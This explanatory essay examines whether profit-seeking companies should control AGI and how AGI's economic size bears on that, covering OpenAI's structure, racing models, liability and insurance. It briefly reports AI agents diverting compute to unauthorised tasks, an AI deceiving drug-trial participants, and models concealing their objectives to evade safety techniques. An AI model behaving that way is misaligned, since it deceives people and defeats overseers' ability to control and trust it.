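# Profit-driven control of AGI and the debate over its economic size

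## Why AGI's ownership and its economic size are argued about together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it, and all of them answer to investors. Some people ask whether a profit-seeking company should control AGI at all. Others ask how much AGI would speed up economic growth, and how much of the gain its owner could keep. The answer to the second question affects how much the first one matters. If AGI matters about as much as the spreadsheet did, its owner would be another rich software company, and ordinary company law would probably be enough to govern it. If AGI multiplies the output of the whole economy, even a small share of the gain would make its owner richer than most countries, and who sits on its board would matter a great deal.

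People use the term AGI loosely. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a report on OpenAI's confidential filing to go public, Fortune (2026) described it as AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, which today's best models arguably do already. Only the Charter's definition directly links AGI to the labour market, since a system that met it could in principle take over most paid work.

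Transformative AI is a related term that defines AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more concrete tests was whether AI could do, unaided and for about what human workers cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of its wages. AI could also meet the definition while doing much less than a person can, for example if it only did scientific research but did it extremely well. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, wrote that readers tend to take the phrase to mean a smaller change. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was much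 larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Doubling times make differences in growth rates easier to see. An economy with an annual growth rate of *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 35 years at 2%, roughly the American pace of recent decades, and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, an economy grows by 22% at the 2% rate and becomes almost 14 times as large at the 30% rate. Economists disagree sharply about whether AGI could push growth anywhere near 30%.

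Suppose, for illustration, that AGI's owner keeps 5% of whatever AGI adds to yearly output, and that the economy would have grown at 2% a year without it. If AGI lifts growth to 3%, then after ten years the owner's yearly share is 0.6% of the starting economy. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, that is around $190 billion a year. This is an enormous sum for one company, but governments have some experience dealing with enormous companies. If AGI lifts growth to 30%, the owner's yearly share after ten years is 63% of the starting economy, and nobody has experience dealing with a company that takes in so much.

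### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act in the interest of the company and its owners. OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider the interests of workers, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially.

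That rule is a concern when a product has large externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles*, against his own company's interest, that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. If a company sells access to such a model and a customer uses it that way, the people who fall ill took no part in the sale. Directors of an ordinary corporation may consider that harm only if it would also hurt the stockholders, through lawsuits or lost customers.

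A public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, loosens this by requiring its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Enforcement is weak. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders can sue over this balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors satisfy the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

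The first written ruling on directors' duties when control of a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes hands came in July 2026. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had accepted a rescue loan that could raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in 2021. Stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case, holding that PBC directors do not have the usual duty to seek the best price in a sale of control.

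So the PBC form gives directors considerable freedom to put a mission ahead of money, but people disagree about how far it requires them to. OpenAI has been a PBC since October 2025, and its *Our structure* says the form requires a company to advance its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, calls this a mischaracterisation because in practice the law only allows it. The wording of the statute supports OpenAI's reading, since the balancing is mandatory. But the people a mission is meant to help cannot sue to enforce it, which is Zvi's main point.

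### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On 11 March 2019, it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and pay investors and employees a limited return (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI said it needed investors because the most striking AI systems used the most computing power, so it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. It limited returns because, if it succeeded in building AGI, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors.

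Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it to need more money than any nonprofit had probably ever raised. For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way raises $4.6 billion a year.

The nonprofit kept control, at least on paper, through its board, which governed the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. One of the directors was Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI three years earlier. The Charter also committed OpenAI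 to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2019 announcement that merging with such a rival might leave investors with nothing.

The cap was a multiple of the money invested, set at 100 for the first round. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. Any returns above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI would negotiate the multiple separately with each later investor and expected it to fall, and by 2021 Altman put it in single digits.

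| What a $10 million stake earns | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (20 times) | $200 million | nothing | 0% |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion (10,000 times) | $1 billion | $99 billion | 99% |

The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI went beyond being an excellent company and succeeded on an unprecedented scale, in which case nearly all the returns would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have worked just as well, and at 10 the nonprofit's share would have started at $100 million. Choosing 100 was in effect a bet on how big AGI would be. Yet the same announcement predicted that AGI would have "as broad impact as the computer itself", which is fairly modest by the standards of transformative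 AI, since computers made several companies very rich but did not bring growth of 30% a year.

According to press reports in 2023, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten years it would be 6.2 times as high, so the first investors' limit would exceed 600 times their investment by 2035, and the $10 million stake could return $6.2 billion. How much the cap would constrain investors depended on the economy's growth rate, which nobody knew. If the economy grew at 2% a year, the cap would soon stop limiting much. At 30%, the investors' maximum return would shrink every year relative to the rest of the economy.

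OpenAI removed the cap on investor returns in its 2025 restructuring, when reaching it was no longer a remote possibility. The company was valued at around $500 billion, and the columnist Matt Levine had estimated that investors could collect at most about $272 billion under all the caps combined. Zvi cites this estimate but thinks it is too low.

### How people took it

Tech Brew's *OpenAI, You've Changed* (2019) presented OpenAI's new structure alongside its 2015 promise without spelling out the difference. TechCrunch reported a worry that the returns were "limited" in name only. The Berkeley professor Ben Recht doubted the whole enterprise and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

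Alex Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* is the best record of why people disagreed. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who didn't feel very strongly either way, wrote it the day after the announcement but held it back for some time because the subject was so touchy. The critics he describes felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI for standing outside the incentives of ordinary companies. They asked what would prevent a further slide, whether the 100x cap on investors' returns could later become 1,000x, and whether directors with stakes could use their new wealth to sway the rest of the board. Most supporters thought AGI had at least a 5% chance of arriving soon. They saw a profit-making arm as a necessary evil, because without the money OpenAI would have no part in building AGI and no say in the policy around it.

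Irpan thought the two camps were arguing about the wrong thing. He wrote that the critics understood OpenAI's reasoning but didn't believe that OpenAI believed it. They thought the talk of AGI was a cover story for OpenAI's need to stay solvent. This seems right for 2019, and it explains why the argument made no progress, since people were debating a legal structure when they really disagreed about a forecast.

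*Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy*, a draft from December 2021, considers what would happen if OpenAI's plan worked, a question few people asked at the time. OpenAI would make AGI, pay investors 100 times their investment, come to dominate much of the economy, and send the remaining profits to a nonprofit run by a handful of executives and directors. The draft rates this outcome as very unlikely, and the people at OpenAI as about as well-meaning as one could hope for in a technology company. Even so, the cap on investors' returns would have kept the remaining wealth from them without settling who should have it.

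### Four combinations of views

Whether a person accepts commercial control of AGI depends partly on how large they expect its economic size to be, but also on who bears the harms, who else could pay for the work, and how much of the gain reaches the public anyway. People who forecast a large or a small size can either accept or reject commercial control, and all four positions have defenders, or at least arguments that support them.

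People who expect AGI to have a huge economic effect and reject commercial control of it have the most direct argument. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written against OpenAI's restructuring, says the company's founders chose the nonprofit form because they expected harm to the public if an entity with proprietary profit motives developed AGI. Altman once said that if OpenAI succeeded it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe" (roughly, everything that anyone starting from here could ever reach), and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". If AGI is worth anything close to that much, investors would be willing to pay for the work in return for only part of the value, and every extra percentage point they hold is a vast loss to everybody else.

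One can also consistently expect AGI to have a huge economic effect and accept a company controlling it. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Most of the benefit of electricity went to the people who used it, and on this view a company that sells AGI cheaply to everyone spreads power more widely than a closed project would. Both men run a company developing AGI, so one would expect them to argue this. They also support outside restraint on companies, conceding that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are "hard to escape" and calling for an international organisation that could help the world slow development when necessary.

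The case against commercial control doesn't depend on a forecast of large economic growth. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that once OpenAI lifted its profit cap, investors' expectations would push it to release systems faster and with too little care for safety, security and fairness. This concern would hold even if AI never added a tenth of a percentage point to growth, just as a drug company can do serious harm without transforming the economy. Surveillance is a similar case. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats AI's power to help authoritarian governments suppress dissent as serious and possibly irreversible, but still ranks it far below an industrial revolution.

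The remaining group expects a moderate effect and doesn't much mind who owns AGI. In their view, if AI is one more useful technology, competition, regulation and the courts can deal with it as they have dealt with others, and investors can risk their own money. Irpan came close to this view in 2019. He gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045, and reasoned that if it failed to arrive soon, some venture capitalists would lose money they had knowingly gambled and some interesting research would get done. His doubt was tentative and concerned timing more than size. By the time he published the post, he had moved the date for a 10% chance up to 2035.

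## The case against profit-driven control of AGI

People who object to commercial control of AGI make four separate arguments. The first is that a company can profit from risks that fall on other people. The second is that companies in a race skimp on precautions. The third is that a company that needs money and scarce staff tends to abandon its mission, even if its founders were sincere. The fourth is that nobody chose the company's shareholders to own something so valuable. These arguments rest on different facts, so refuting one does not refute the others.

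### Harm the company doesn't pay for

Suppose a company can launch a powerful new model early, with a 90% chance of earning $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. If the harm occurs, the victims sue, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, because that is all it has.

The company expects to gain $40 billion (90% of $100 billion, minus 10% of $500 billion), so directors who answer to stockholders have a good reason to launch. The company and its victims together expect to lose $110 billion (90% of $100 billion, minus 10% of $2 trillion). The victims expect to lose the difference, $150 billion, after compensation.

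Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to compensate everyone it harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that for a rich company this matters only in a very large catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion. A company with $500 billion could pay for Katrina four times over, but for only about 3% of the pandemic. Anyone who thinks AI can't cause a disaster on the scale of the pandemic has little reason to worry about companies running out of money.

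Courts can fail to address smaller harms too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a company releasing a model that makes cyberattacks easier, with most of the harm falling on the people and institutions attacked. Victims may struggle to prove who was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers, application builders and deployers share responsibility, and that outsiders can't see much of how companies manage risk.

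The calculation so far leaves out the benefit to customers. Suppose a successful launch is worth $300 billion to them beyond what they pay. With a 90% chance of success, that adds $270 billion to the expected total, which becomes a gain of $160 billion. The launch is then good for the world, even though the company still ignores most of the harm it might do. The break-even point is a customer benefit of about $122 billion. The case against launching therefore depends on the size of both externalities, and nobody knows either one for AGI. Companies also tend to ignore the benefit their research gives to others, who learn from it without paying. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an optional adjustment for this.

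Critics can accept the launch and still keep most of their argument, which is stronger as a complaint about too little care than about launching at all. In the favourable version, with the happy customers, cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $6 billion to the company, which is 1% of the difference between earning $100 billion and losing $500 billion. The same cut is worth $24 billion to everybody together. The company would therefore turn down a $10 billion safety measure that was worth more than twice its price to everybody together. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, blamed underinvestment in safety on "privatized profits but socialized harms".

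Formal economic models don't give a single answer either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every company, but each investor treats that chance as fixed. In an economy with one sector, companies can therefore install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. With two sectors, Pinter found a case where companies install too little AI in one of them, the device industry. More AI there made software relatively scarce and raised its price, which gave the agents in software companies more reason to do useful work, and total diversion fell.

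*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that if a technology's potential damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when its productivity grows faster. In this model, a forecast of explosive growth from AGI could be a reason to wait, though people usually offer it as a reason to hurry. This depends on the dangers growing in proportion to productivity. That seems plausible for biology, where an AI model that is better at helping researchers may also be better at helping someone make a pathogen.

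None of this yet shows that a profit-seeking company is the wrong owner, because self-interest would make companies careful if the law could make them pay for the risks they create. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when a near miss causes a smaller harm. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part and causes each of them $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, and awards each victim an extra $20 million. The company pays for the risk before any catastrophe, while it still has the money and the courts still function.

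Weil concedes that this fails if catastrophes come without warning. In the invented example, charging for harm alone would also lead a company to refuse a launch worth $160 billion to the world, because it would expect to lose $110 billion after paying for every harm. He proposes subsidising the benefits separately. That is sensible but demanding for governments, which would have to put a price on both the harms and the benefits.

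### Racing

The second argument holds even if a disaster would hurt the company as much as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

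A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. In exchange it accepts an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n*. The two effects balance at

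*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full precautions if that comes to more than 1. More rivals mean fewer precautions, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own recklessness.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas at *μ* = 2, where the full range of ability counts for twice as much as the full range of precautions.

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
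|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about ability raises the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak compensates by being reckless. When everyone's ability is public, the leader is careful if it is far ahead but careless if the runner-up is close. Adding teams usually raises the danger too. But if ability matters much more than precautions and teams know only their own ability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. At *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

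The model doesn't include profit directly, but profit can affect enmity. A shareholder has an enmity of exactly 1 if their stake would be worthless after either a rival's win or a disaster. A charity that wants AGI to go well and doesn't care who builds it has an enmity of 0, and in the model a race among such charities would be perfectly safe. OpenAI's Charter promised to help a careful rival, which was in effect a promise of low enmity.

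Real owners' interests are less clear-cut than this. Google builds its own models but has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it wouldn't lose everything if Anthropic won. And OpenAI joined the race as a nonprofit. Altman wrote in a 2015 email, which *Not for Private Gain* reproduces, that if AI was coming anyway it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival company xAI, gives a similar reason for speeding up after years of holding back: "it's happening whether I do it or not". Taking away the shareholders would remove one source of enmity but leave pride, ideology and national rivalry.

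The result also depends heavily on there being a single winner. If the runner-up can sell an AI system that is nearly as good a few months later, companies lose less by coming second and can be more cautious. Friedman, however, thinks large first-mover advantages in market share and access to capital are plausible. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although customers may well pay more for a reliable product. The teams also choose only once, with no regulator and no way to make a deal.

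That last assumption affects whether companies should disclose their abilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. Hidden abilities make it harder for the companies to sustain a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Armstrong and his co-authors favor secrecy about abilities in many cases, though they acknowledge that it hinders trust. The newer result seems the better guide for companies that interact repeatedly. In the newer model, a high enough risk also rules out racing altogether, so companies that could see the danger clearly might slow down out of self-interest.

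Experimental evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their position in the race, what their opponent did and how the first round went. These findings came from unplanned, exploratory analysis. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act without one.

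Racing makes developers less careful and also leaves them less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI systems may themselves do much of this research. The faster developers move from one level of capability to the next, the less research they can get from the systems at each level before they have to control stronger ones.

### How a mission wears away

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains the idea and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic. In Hart and Zingales's version, a bidder offers to buy a company at a higher price and plans to increase its profits by making it "dirty". Most shareholders might prefer to keep it clean, but each holds so few shares that their own choice hardly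 affects the outcome. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to keep the company clean and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the bid. Refusing the offer is worth only a tenth of a cent to them, so they sell. Boards anticipate such bids and make their companies dirty themselves to avoid losing control.

OpenAI and Anthropic built their structures to keep shareholders like these away from the board. The chapter argues that they should have guarded against key employees and suppliers instead. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing, but it can't pay for them in cash, and banks won't lend much to a business with such uncertain prospects. So it pays in shares, and its researchers and suppliers come to want what shareholders want. An employee who earns only a salary prefers a stable employer, but one with a large stake gains from a risky strategy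 that could multiply the value of that stake. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". Unlike ordinary investors, they can stop the company by quitting or switching off the servers.

The sums involved are large enough to change people's minds. A sale of employee shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

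The chapter's main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board fired Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Its explanation of these events is, by its own account, speculative. Employees with millions of dollars at stake had a strong reason to want him back, but so did employees who thought the board had made a mistake, and many probably had both reasons.

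OpenAI's own explanation for wanting to restructure is stronger evidence, because the company openly describes the same pressure. In a court filing that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, OpenAI said that its significant competitors could all offer conventional shares, which investors and skilled staff found attractive. It added that recent investors had insisted on ways out of their commitments, or their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its structure. Founders can give in to this pressure without being hypocrites. They take investors' money because they can't do the research without it, then offer shares because rivals do, then loosen the limits on profit because the next investors ask. Each step can look like the responsible way to keep a careful company competitive.

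The chapter discusses some possible remedies and argues that most are weak. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets, but share awards typically run for about three years, and some dangers may take far longer to appear. It could also borrow at low interest from lenders who would receive shares if it abandoned its mission, but few such lenders exist. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing would also bring back the dispersed shareholders in Hart and Zingales's original account.

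The drift argument is slightly too broad to be a case against profit-seeking companies in particular. The board that lost in 2023 was a nonprofit board with no shareholders to please, but it needed people and computers, as any private organisation at the frontier does. So the argument counts against funding AGI with promises of future profit, whatever the organisation's legal form.

### Who should own something so valuable

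Hart, Zingales, Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and ten former OpenAI employees signed *Not for Private Gain*, the April 2025 letter that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI planned to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. The signatories relied largely on statements by OpenAI's own leaders, who expected AGI to create "close to infinite wealth". Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no right to them.

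The signatories wrote that, under the plan, AGI would presumably belong to the new corporation and its investors. The nonprofit could have subsidised access to AGI, or even handed control of it to a government body, if that was best for humanity, but shareholders would have little reason to agree to either.

OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would receive a large shareholding and become one of the best-resourced charities in history. The signatories thought this missed the point, and compared it to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to spend the money on other good causes. The comparison is effective because it separates distributing money from distributing control. A tax or a profit cap can spread the money, but the owners still decide what AGI does and who may use it.

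Twelve former OpenAI employees made a related argument in a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they argued that a company controlled by shareholders couldn't credibly promise to stop and help a rival, because shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up". This pressure corresponds to enmity in the racing model. The former employees also said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom turned down other offers in order to join.

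One of them, Todor Markov, called the Charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. He worked for Anthropic by then, which is some reason for caution. But he said in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and he stood to lose a lot of money if the suit succeeded. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic. The judge declined to accept the brief, finding that its factual claims didn't help with the legal questions before her.

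This argument applies to companies other than OpenAI less than its admirers tend to assume. The letter's signatories say in a footnote that they don't think it impossible for a commercial company to build AGI responsibly. They object that OpenAI made promises, raised $130.5 million from donors on the strength of its mission, and then wanted to be released from those promises. Google never made such promises. OpenAI made a partial concession in May 2025 by agreeing to keep the nonprofit in control, but the former employee Page Hedley told Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, that this had "little impact" on the signatories' concerns.

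The question of legitimacy applies to every company. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in 2024, and finds that both present AGI as inevitable and their own companies as indispensable. A close reading of two essays can't show that anyone believed them. But Barkett's underlying worry is that these companies are making decisions on everyone's behalf and no voter can remove them, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the essays.

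Voters can't remove a nonprofit's directors either. The signatories answer that attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. That is a real difference from a public benefit corporation, but Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account, and would prefer a federal charter for frontier AI companies. Someone who objects to AGI's owners because nobody elected them should probably want some form of public control, and would find OpenAI's old structure only a modest improvement.

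## The case for letting commercial companies build AGI

Defenders of commercial AGI mostly argue that companies are a better choice than the alternatives, though few think shareholders are its ideal owners. They say that somebody will probably build AGI, that it will cost a great deal, and that the other candidates are poorer or more dangerous. Much of this argument comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an obvious interest in promoting it.

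### Who else could pay

OpenAI's founders originally thought donations could pay for its work. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers say that plan failed because the need for computing power grew so much. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Altman's 2019 forecast that OpenAI would need more money than any nonprofit had raised now looks like an understatement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion, or about 174 years of fundraising by the charity United Way.

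So donations can't pay for frontier AI as companies now build it, but that doesn't mean investors need unlimited returns. OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft under the profit cap, and its lawyers credit the capped structure with "dramatic advancements". They also say that the structure kept many potential investors out of recent funding rounds. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that this seems to conflict with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than OpenAI sought. Both could be true, since a round can fill up even after many investors decline. The investors who did put in money had insisted on a simpler structure, so the full round doesn't prove that they would have accepted the old terms permanently.

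A more basic objection is that much of the cost comes from the race itself. To explain why OpenAI needed so much money, the lawyers pointed to Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google's plan to spend $75 billion. If every company halved its spending, each could probably keep its place in the race, and AGI would arrive later. The capital argument is therefore persuasive if nobody can slow the race, but much less persuasive to someone who wants to slow it.

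### Many companies instead of one

When OpenAI conceded on nonprofit control in May 2025, it also published a letter from Altman to employees explaining why it would remove the profit cap (OpenAI, 2025). Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He didn't spell out why, but presumably he thought that a sole owner of AGI could charge almost anything, so a cap would be needed to return the excess to the public, whereas competition between several sellers would push prices down and leave most of the gain with customers.

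However, a high cap on returns costs investors nothing if competition keeps profits low. Suppose someone invests $10 million in a company that caps returns at 100 times the investment. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance that AGI has many sellers and the stake returns $30 million, and a 5% chance that the company dominates and the stake would return $5 billion without the cap. The cap doesn't affect the $30 million but cuts the $5 billion to $1 billion. Removing it raises the investor's expected return from about $79 million to about $279 million, and the whole increase comes from the case the cap was meant for, where one company dominates.

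Altman could have made a better argument, that low caps can limit investors' returns even when a company is very successful but far from dominant. Later investors' returns were capped at much less than 100 times their investment, and by 2025 OpenAI was worth more than Levine's estimate of all the caps combined. But OpenAI could have dealt with that by raising the caps.

The letter also argues for spreading AI widely. Altman recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought AI should stay with a few trusted people who could "handle it". He now wanted everyone to have it, with few restrictions, and expected the good uses to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Altman and Pachocki developed this argument in their June 2026 post. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that the post came out alongside OpenAI's announcement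 that it had filed to go public. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and argue that spreading power is safer because more people can then help society adapt. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

The car is a slightly awkward example. Crash tests and seatbelts became common decades after cars did, and societies could learn that slowly because each crash killed only a few people. Having access to AGI is also different from controlling it, since a customer with a personal AGI would depend on a company that could raise the price, change the model or close the account.

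Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, go further towards sharing control. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* notes that OpenAI has released two of these and Anthropic none, and quotes Altman criticising people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". But nobody can take back a downloaded model from someone using it to attack a hospital. OpenAI also doesn't release its strongest models as open-weight models.

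It's also unclear how long there would be many AGI companies. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI systems that do AI research will determine the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. If the first company to do this pulls far ahead, competition will do little to spread the gains, and the old profit cap would have been useful.

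### What customers, insurers and courts can punish

A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants one that follows instructions, so some of the work that makes AI safer also makes it easier to sell. Companies that sell harmful products also get sued. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank report, notes that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic has agreed to settle one lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

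Insurers can demand precautions before anyone gets hurt, which courts usually can't. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still base much of their fire law on codes from private bodies like it. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, explains why insurers may care more about precautions than their customers do. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner has little reason to pay for that. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood pays fewer claims when fires don't spread.

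Many insurers, however, are withdrawing from AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS says this is largely because insurers can't see which models their customers run or how they control them. Some specialists sell AI cover, but generally for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for 0.015% of the $2 trillion disaster imagined in the previous section. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that even the insurance industry "in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the largest losses, as it does for nuclear power. That might bring insurers back, but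 taxpayers would then bear much of the catastrophic risk.

Because disasters are rare, customers also have little evidence of which companies are careful. Suppose a careless company runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and a careful rival runs none. There is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong for ten years. Both companies would then have spotless records, and the careless one would probably have been cheaper. Customers can't easily look inside the models either. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned as a result.

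Pressure from customers to fix everyday failures can also help prevent rare ones if both have the same cause. An agent that ignores instructions about a spreadsheet may also ignore more important instructions, and fixing one problem may fix the other. This pressure doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a customer who wants a model's help making a pathogen has no reason to complain when it helps.

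Customers can even push companies to be less careful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promoted new models by saying its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, while OpenAI warned that its own safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic may have reduced interventions by targeting its safeguards better, which would help a doctor with an ordinary question. But customers are far more likely to notice when a model wrongly refuses their question than when it wrongly answers someone else's.

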